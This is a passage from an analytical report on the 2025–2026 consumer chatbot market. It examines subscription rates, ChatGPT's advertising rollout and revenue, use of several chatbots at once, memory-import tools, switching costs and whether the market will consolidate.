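| Perplexity | 21% | 9% | 31% |
| Grok | 18% | 3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 5% | 20% |
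| Gemini | 12% | 6% | 18% |

Zou emphasizes that Claude has the highest rate of any chatbot, but its two-point lead over ChatGPT could easily be due to chance because the sample contains only about 680 Claude users. ChatGPT is slightly ahead among people who pay for themselves. The gap between these two and Gemini is much more convincing, and it fits with Gemini having many occasional users, who have little reason to buy higher limits.

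The levels are probably far too high. If 25% of ChatGPT's users pay for it themselves, they make up about 21% of all AI users. About half of American adults use chatbots, so roughly one adult in ten would be paying for ChatGPT alone. Yet Michigan Public (2026) reported spending data showing that only about 3% of US households were paying for any AI in February 2026. A household counts if any member pays, so the household rate should be higher than the rate among adults.

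Part of the discrepancy may come from the spending data, which could miss subscriptions bought through app stores or bundled with other services. Zou's paid volunteers are also likely to be keener on AI than the average user.

Sensor Tower measures spending directly, though only on phones. It estimates that Claude's average mobile revenue per US user rose from less than $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026. If that is a monthly figure, it corresponds to one $20 subscription for every seven users, or fewer subscriptions if some people buy more expensive plans. The estimate excludes subscriptions bought on Claude's website, so total revenue per user is probably higher. The increase is more impressive because Claude's audience was growing quickly over the same months, and newcomers usually try a free plan first.

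### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI confirmed on 16 January 2026 that it would show ads in ChatGPT, and started on 9 February with adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. According to PPC Land, the first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared. At that price, OpenAI earns 6 cents each time it shows an ad, so two ads a month would more than cover the $0.08 cost of the free user in the earlier example.

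The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI maintains that they don't influence what the answers contain. They spread quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Where ChatGPT shows ads | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | United States | $100 million |
| 11 August | Also the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea | Not announced |
| 31 August | More than 40 countries | $1 billion |
| 21 October | 89 countries, including 26 being added | Not announced |

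The revenue figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* describe the expansion. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that the ads expanded to India in late August, again on both the Free and Go plans, so people in their free year of Go were not exempt.

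Annualized revenue is recent income projected over a full year, so OpenAI had reached a pace of $1 billion a year but had actually taken in much less by then. The Daily Upside notes that in April the company expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. Even if ads had earned money at the $1 billion pace from the first day, they would have brought in less than $0.6 billion by the end of August. To reach $2.5 billion, OpenAI would have to take in almost $2 billion in the last four months of the year, an annualized pace of nearly $6 billion.

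Advertising so far pays for only a small part of free use. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is 8 cents a month for each of about a billion weekly users, while OpenAI spends about a dollar a month per user on running its models. The 8-cent average includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries where ads had only just started, so it could grow considerably.

Many American ChatGPT users still saw few ads in the first half of 2026. WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort* (2026) reports that 85% of Free and Go users were eligible to see ads in March, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. The newsletter Sensemaker cites a Sensor Tower estimate that 17% of daily users saw ads in May. The share of US ChatGPT chats carrying an ad rose from 14% in May to 26% in June, according to Similarweb data reported by The Next Web.

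### Have the ads driven people away?

There is no sign that ads caused a large loss of users. OpenAI's count of weekly users grew by 300 million between February and September 2026. ChatGPT's web visits also grew faster between July and October in the United States (26%), where ads had run longest, than worldwide (11%). Ads could still have slowed this growth, and OpenAI's removal of the limits on free text chats in the middle of that period could have hidden the effect. These totals also can't show whether some people visited slightly less often because of the ads.

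Similarweb also found that 65% of people continued chatting after an ad appeared. This figure means little unless we know how many continue at the same point in a chat without an ad, because people often stop once they have their answer.

OpenAI reported in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", but did not publish the numbers. It could settle the question by withholding ads from a random group of free users for several months and comparing how often they return with how often users who see ads return. It may well have run such a test already.

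People dislike ads enough to say they would pay to avoid them. In an experiment in Zou's survey, respondents chose between imaginary plans that differed in price, privacy terms and amount of sponsored content. They placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations, so they valued avoiding sponsored content at less than that. People tend to overstate what they will spend when they choose between imaginary plans, and anyone who minds ads in ChatGPT can also use another free chatbot.

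### Why use and revenue rank companies differently

A chatbot's revenue depends on how many people use it, what proportion pay, how much they pay and how many ads the others see. Gemini illustrates how much the second of these matters. Applying Zou's payment rates to the number of users in the same survey gives the following:

| Share of US AI users, June 2026 | Used it in the past month | Pay for it themselves |
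|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 21% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 9% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 8% |

Gemini has 2.3 times as many users as Claude but only about 1.2 times as many people who pay for it themselves. If the average Claude subscriber spends a quarter more than the average Gemini subscriber, Claude earns more from American consumers than Gemini does. The survey probably overstates Claude's audience, so Gemini's true lead would be larger. But the price of a Google AI plan also covers storage, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to count as Gemini's revenue.

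The rankings differ even more among businesses. Sensemaker reported that in June 2026, 41% of the more than 70,000 US companies in Ramp's spending data paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI. ChatGPT had several times as many web visits as Claude. The percentages are shares of companies, not of spending, and Ramp's customers may not be typical.

Sales to businesses also help pay for free consumer chatbots. These sales already bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra. Anthropic can use its business income to keep Claude free and without ads, even if only a small share of consumers ever use it.

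## Using several chatbots, switching and lock-in

ChatGPT's share of web visits fell almost entirely because its rivals grew, but that doesn't show whether they won over its users. Many people use several chatbots, so Gemini or Claude can gain a user without ChatGPT losing one. The more easily these people could move most of their use to another chatbot, the less secure any leader is.

### How many people use more than one

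Estimates of multihoming run from 20% to more than 80%, mainly because they count different things:

| Source | People covered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | 170 AI users in many countries, late 2025 | Used at least two of seven chatbots in the past six months | 82.4% |
| Zou | 1,999 US AI users, June 2026 | Has tried a second chatbot | About 80% |
| Zou | The same | Used both ChatGPT and Gemini in the past month | At least 63% |
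| Zou | The same | Relies on different chatbots for different tasks | About 43% |
| Apptopia | AI app users, January 2026 | Uses more than one chatbot app | About 20% |

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports that 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both.

*Beyond Benchmarks* recruited mainly through Reddit communities about AI and productivity. Four in five respondents used AI daily, and software developers were the largest occupational group, so its 82.4% figure describes enthusiasts. Even so, they had used an average of only 2.8 chatbots in six months. Adding up the past-month percentages in Zou's survey gives an average of 2.9 in one month, so trying several chatbots seems to be normal among American AI users, though Zou's paid volunteers may be keener on AI than most.

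Apptopia's one-in-five figure, which Nolan reported, covers only apps, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser counts as using one chatbot. The true share of people who use more than one is therefore almost certainly higher.

The 43% figure is the best guide to how many people depend on more than one chatbot. Zou asked people which chatbot they mainly used for each kind of task they did, and 43% named at least two. The average was about 1.6. A typical AI user therefore tries about three chatbots in a month but relies on one or two. The measure leaves out anyone who puts the same question to two chatbots to compare the answers. It also counts someone who uses ChatGPT for five kinds of task and Claude for one the same as someone who uses each for three.

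People who mainly use Claude are the most likely to also rely on another chatbot (51%), which fits Claude's strength in coding. People who mainly use Gemini are the least likely to do so (38%).

### Whether rivals take ChatGPT's users

Most people who use ChatGPT's rivals also use ChatGPT. In Zou's survey, only 14.3% of AI users had not used ChatGPT in the past month. Even if all of them had used Gemini, they would have made up less than a fifth of its users, so more than four fifths of Gemini's users had also used ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, at least 58% of Claude's users had also used ChatGPT.

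A shared user can still be a loss for ChatGPT if most of that person's questions now go elsewhere. *Beyond Benchmarks* looked for such moves by asking the users of each chatbot whether they had switched to it from a different main one:

| Chatbot | People who switched to it | Of these, came from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21 | 18 |
| Claude | 14 | 11 |
| Mistral | 8 | 6 |
| Grok | 6 | 5 |

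That makes 40 moves from ChatGPT to these four, while 12 people had switched to ChatGPT from anywhere. The overall movement away from ChatGPT is probably real for this group of enthusiasts, but the percentages are much less certain. A result of 11 out of 14 people, for example, is compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about 49% to 95%.

The table also doesn't show that ChatGPT was especially bad at keeping users. It was the first chatbot for 100 of its users in the survey, while the other six were the first for only about 46 people in total, so most switchers would have come from ChatGPT even if its users were no more likely to leave than users of the other chatbots.

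Few switchers seem to have given up ChatGPT completely. Only 12 of the 170 people had not used it in the past six months, so most switchers had probably made it their second choice, though some may have stopped using it during those months.

### Growth around new launches

Cohen and colleagues argue that chatbots are not competing for a fixed number of users. Using Sensor Tower's worldwide app data from May 2023 to December 2025, they compared the 30 days before and after 15 launches by six chatbots. The total number of daily users across seven apps was higher after every launch, by 13.7% on average. It rose 8.2% after Claude 3.5 Sonnet launched in June 2024 and 19.1% after OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025. ChatGPT gained users after the Claude launch, and Claude gained users after the o3 launch.

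ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 89% to about 79% during the study, but its daily users more than tripled, from 122 million to 392 million. These figures don't show how many users it would have had without its rivals.

The launch figures can't settle that. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 30-day windows overlap, that a growing market tends to keep growing, and that press coverage or the season could explain part of the growth. How much this matters depends on how fast the market was growing anyway. ChatGPT's figures imply that daily users across all seven apps rose from about 137 million to about 499 million. If that growth was spread over the full 31 months, it was about 4% a month, and 13.7% around a launch would be unusually fast. If most of it came in the last 12 months, it was about 11% a month, and growth around launches was not much faster than usual.

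Multihoming creates a second difficulty, because the total counts a person once for each app. Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT every day, and after a launch 20 of them start using Claude every day too, asking it half of their questions. User counts would show the category growing by 20%, from 100 daily users to 120, with ChatGPT still at 100, even though nobody new has started using AI and ChatGPT has lost 10% of its questions.

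Growth can also hide the loss of potential users to rivals. The rivals' combined daily users rose from about 15 million to about 107 million. If ChatGPT had kept its 89% share of the total, it would have ended with about 444 million daily users, 52 million more than it had. Some of those 52 million might have chosen ChatGPT if Gemini hadn't existed, and others might have used no chatbot at all.

*Three Winning AI Strategies*, the later journal version of the study by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, concludes that launches benefit the launching company "without measurably harming rivals". That claim is safer, as long as readers remember that the study measured the number of users, not how many questions they asked or how much time they spent.

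### Scale, ecosystem and premium

The same study describes three strategies that were all working at the end of 2025. ChatGPT pursued scale, Gemini supported Google's wider business, and Claude sold to a small group willing to pay. The first three rows come from Cohen and colleagues, and the last combines their revenue figures with the proportion of monthly users who open each app on a typical day:

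| Worldwide mobile apps, December 2025 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 392 million | Over 60 million | About 2.5 million |
| Share of daily users of seven apps | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Yearly revenue per daily user | $8.76 | $0.66 | $27.74 |
| Yearly revenue per monthly user | $3.81 | $0.11 | $5.41 |

The study emphasizes that Claude earned more than three times as much per user as ChatGPT, but this figure is based on daily users. Per monthly user, Claude earned about 1.4 times as much. The ratios differ because Claude's subscribers open the app less often, so fewer of them appear in the daily count. Gemini is far behind on both measures, partly because Google earns money from it in ways that app stores don't record.

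Cohen and colleagues don't expect all three strategies to last, and write that "coexistence is not equilibrium". OpenAI has to earn more from people who use ChatGPT for free, Google has to keep justifying the subsidy, and Anthropic has to stay better at something people will pay for. Slower growth or scarcer investment would make all three tasks harder. Claude no longer fits its description as a tiny niche product, since its web visits rose more than sixfold in the year to October 2026.

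### Saved memory and history

A chatbot's memory stores facts about the user, such as their job or preferred writing style, for use in later conversations. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) calls memory the most powerful form of lock-in so far. As an assistant stores more about a person, it becomes more useful to them, and they lose more by leaving. Brcic likens this to a network effect and predicts a winner-take-all market.

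A chatbot's memory of its user is a switching cost, and it is only weakly comparable to a network effect. A messaging app becomes more useful to each person as others join, but ChatGPT's memory of one user doesn't make it more useful to anyone else, so it gives newcomers no reason to choose the biggest chatbot. Memory helps Claude keep its users as much as it helps ChatGPT.

Suppose chatbot A has 80 of 100 users and chatbot B has 20, and each month 2% of each chatbot's users switch to the other. After a year, A has about 68 users. If the chatbots' memory of their users cuts the switching rate to 0.2%, A still has about 79. Lock-in slows A's decline but doesn't attract users to it. For the market to tip toward A, its size has to make it more attractive, so that B's users leave at a higher rate than A's. If 3% of B's users and 0.2% of A's switched each month, A's share would climb toward 94%.

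Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that a company has power over its existing users because it can search years of conversations that they have mostly forgotten and can't reconstruct alone. A user who depends on that record might accept worse terms to keep it.

Neither paper measures how much memory affects switching. Brcic suggests comparing retention with and without memory, which chatbot companies could easily do. There is some evidence that people want long-term memory. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked users what their preferred chatbot lacked, and 12% of the answers mentioned it, second only to image and video generation.

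### Tools for moving memories

In 2026 the companies made this cost much smaller:

| Chatbot | What users can bring from another chatbot | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | A summary of what the other chatbot remembers | From about the start of March 2026 |
| Gemini | The same kind of summary, and full chat history | From 26 March 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Memory, chats and Skills (saved instructions for particular tasks) from Claude | By September 2026 |
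| Meta AI | Files of past chats | By October 2026 |

ITdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms* describes Claude's import tool as a two-step process. Sanglaji (2026) announced Gemini's import tool in *Make the switch*. 蘇 (2026), in *換AI不用重教一次*, explains how to move data in both directions between Claude and ChatGPT, within limits that depend on the user's plan, device and account. Sources differ on how much Claude accepts. ITdaily mentions conversation history, while Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, reports that Claude takes a memory summary instead of chat files.

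To move memories from another chatbot to Gemini, a user copies a prompt that Google supplies, pastes it into the old chatbot, and pastes the answer back into Gemini. Moving chat history takes longer because, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users have to download a file from the other service, which can take up to a day, and then upload it.

Google doesn't offer its tool for work, school or supervised accounts, or to anyone under 18. The tool was initially unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* later announced its extension to the UK. A summary can also omit information, and the user may not notice until the new chatbot gets something wrong.

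Moving data also carries a privacy risk. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models, so a conversation someone had with Claude may end up training Gemini. About 60% of the people in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built software to show that people could move their data more privately.

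It isn't clear how many people have switched because of these tools. Claude's arrived during the boycott of ChatGPT, so its effect can't be separated from the boycott's. Gemini's share of web visits rose for only a few months after its tool appeared and then fell, although Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting the tool in November. People can also copy a chatbot's memory without leaving it, so the tools may lead to more multihoming instead of more switching.

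### Habit

According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, people who switch between the two chatbots have little to relearn once they transfer their saved context. If so, habit may do more than any technical obstacle to keep people from switching.

*Beyond Benchmarks* found that people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among people who came to it after another chatbot. The gap could reflect habit. The authors think early experience shaped people's expectations, so the chance to displace ChatGPT may shrink every month. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had more time to leave before the survey. Those who came later may also have kept another chatbot as their favorite and used ChatGPT only occasionally. Either would produce a gap even without habit.

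Cohen and colleagues see evidence of habit in how often people open ChatGPT's app, but a very useful product would also get frequent use.

Zou asked people to rate the reasons for their choice of chatbot on a five-point scale. People who mainly used Claude gave habit a lower score than any other group did (3.3), and people who mainly used Gemini gave switching costs the lowest score (2.9). Gemini's users were also the least likely to rely on a second chatbot, but difficulty switching doesn't seem to be the reason. Inattention may matter more, as in the search engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

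A price rise would be a good test of how firmly ChatGPT holds its subscribers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, 69 paying users said what they would do if the price rose by 25%:

| Response | Share of paying ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

If subscribers responded to a 25% price increase as they said they would in the survey, those who kept their plans would bring in only 54% of the earlier revenue (43.5% × 1.25), and those who moved to cheaper plans could not make up the difference. OpenAI would lose money on the increase, so it would have little power over its prices. But people can easily threaten to leave in a survey, and it is hard to believe that one subscriber in seven would give up AI altogether over a few dollars a month.

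### Connected accounts, user data and training costs

Users can move memories between chatbots more easily than they can move connections to other services. Sanglaji explains that Gemini can, with the user's permission, draw on Gmail, Google Photos and search history. Importing a summary into Claude doesn't give it the same continuing access. Fideres, an economic consultancy, notes that Copilot works directly inside Windows, Teams and Office, while rival assistants can mostly only read from those programs. These integrations favor Google and Microsoft over the current market leader, but they haven't been enough to make Copilot popular.

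User data could tip the market toward one company, because more users produce more conversations, which help the company improve its model and attract still more users. Brcic and Fideres both describe versions of this loop. It does not appear to be strong, since Claude has matched ChatGPT on standard tests with far fewer users. Conversations may still help with things those tests don't cover, such as tone or knowing when to ask a question.

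The cost of training a model gives large companies a more certain advantage, because they can spread it over more people:

average cost per user = training cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user

If training costs $5 billion a year and serving each user costs $10, the average cost per user is $15 for a chatbot with a billion users and $60 for one with 100 million, so the larger company can give away more. This advantage limits how many companies can compete, but it doesn't determine which of them wins. A new company can also avoid most of the training cost by building on an open-weight model, which its developer lets others download and run.

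### Easy trial and rapid imitation

People can try another chatbot in a minute, usually without paying, and most already have. At least four fifths of Gemini's US users also use ChatGPT, so a large shift between the two could happen if people just opened one more often than the other, without anyone discovering or installing anything new. Multihoming therefore makes the leader's position less stable than its number of users suggests, and it makes a challenger's gains less stable too.

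Rivals also copy successful features quickly. Google introduced its import tool within weeks of Anthropic's (Engadget, *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data*). Daniel McCarthy, a researcher on the study of app launches, told the Robert H. Smith School of Business in April 2026 that Google had long had the best image generator until OpenAI "quickly and decisively" overtook it the previous week.

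Imitation can help a market leader as well as threaten it. If every chatbot soon has the same features, users who expect a rival to be about equally good may stay with the one they have, even if switching is free. Users in *Beyond Benchmarks* rated Claude 3.80 out of 5 for satisfaction and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both 3.78.

### Will the market stay plural or tip?

*Beyond Benchmarks* predicts that several chatbots will coexist, at least among keen users, because each is better at something different. Tom Grant, a researcher at Apptopia, told Nolan that the market could come to resemble video streaming, with a few large services and some room for specialists.

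Brcic expects one winner. Fideres regards a competitive market as possible but warns that digital markets have repeatedly begun with many rivals and ended with one or two. In its account, investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars will want profits that only market power can provide. The two views lead to different predictions:

| | If the market stays plural | If it tips | Evidence so far |
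|---|---|---|---|
| Multihoming | Stays common | Falls as people settle on one chatbot | No repeated survey with the same definition |
| ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to seven websites | Rises and falls with new products | Keeps rising even when rivals improve | 73.1% in October 2025, 53.7% in May 2026, 56.6% in October 2026 |
| Smaller chatbots | Keep their niches | Shrink | Claude has grown; Perplexity, Copilot and Grok have lost share |
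| Terms for free users | Improve | Get worse | ChatGPT removed its limit on text chats but added advertising |

The changes in ChatGPT's share are hard to explain if the market has already tipped, and the share's recovery since May is too small to show that tipping has begun.

Fideres sees signs of consolidation in figures that put the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude at about 85% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Those figures come from a weak source, a website called Command Linux, but Similarweb's estimates of web visits also show the combined share rising. By Momentic's count, the three had 88% of visits to the seven websites in May 2025, 91% in May 2026 and 93% in October.

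Yet the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell sharply over the same period. Three chatbots together now have a larger share of use, but the largest of them has a smaller share than before. Neither prediction quite describes this. If people keep using more than one of them, a market of three strong chatbots could be stable and still be very hard for a fourth to enter. The newest of the main chatbots is DeepSeek's, which came out in January 2025.
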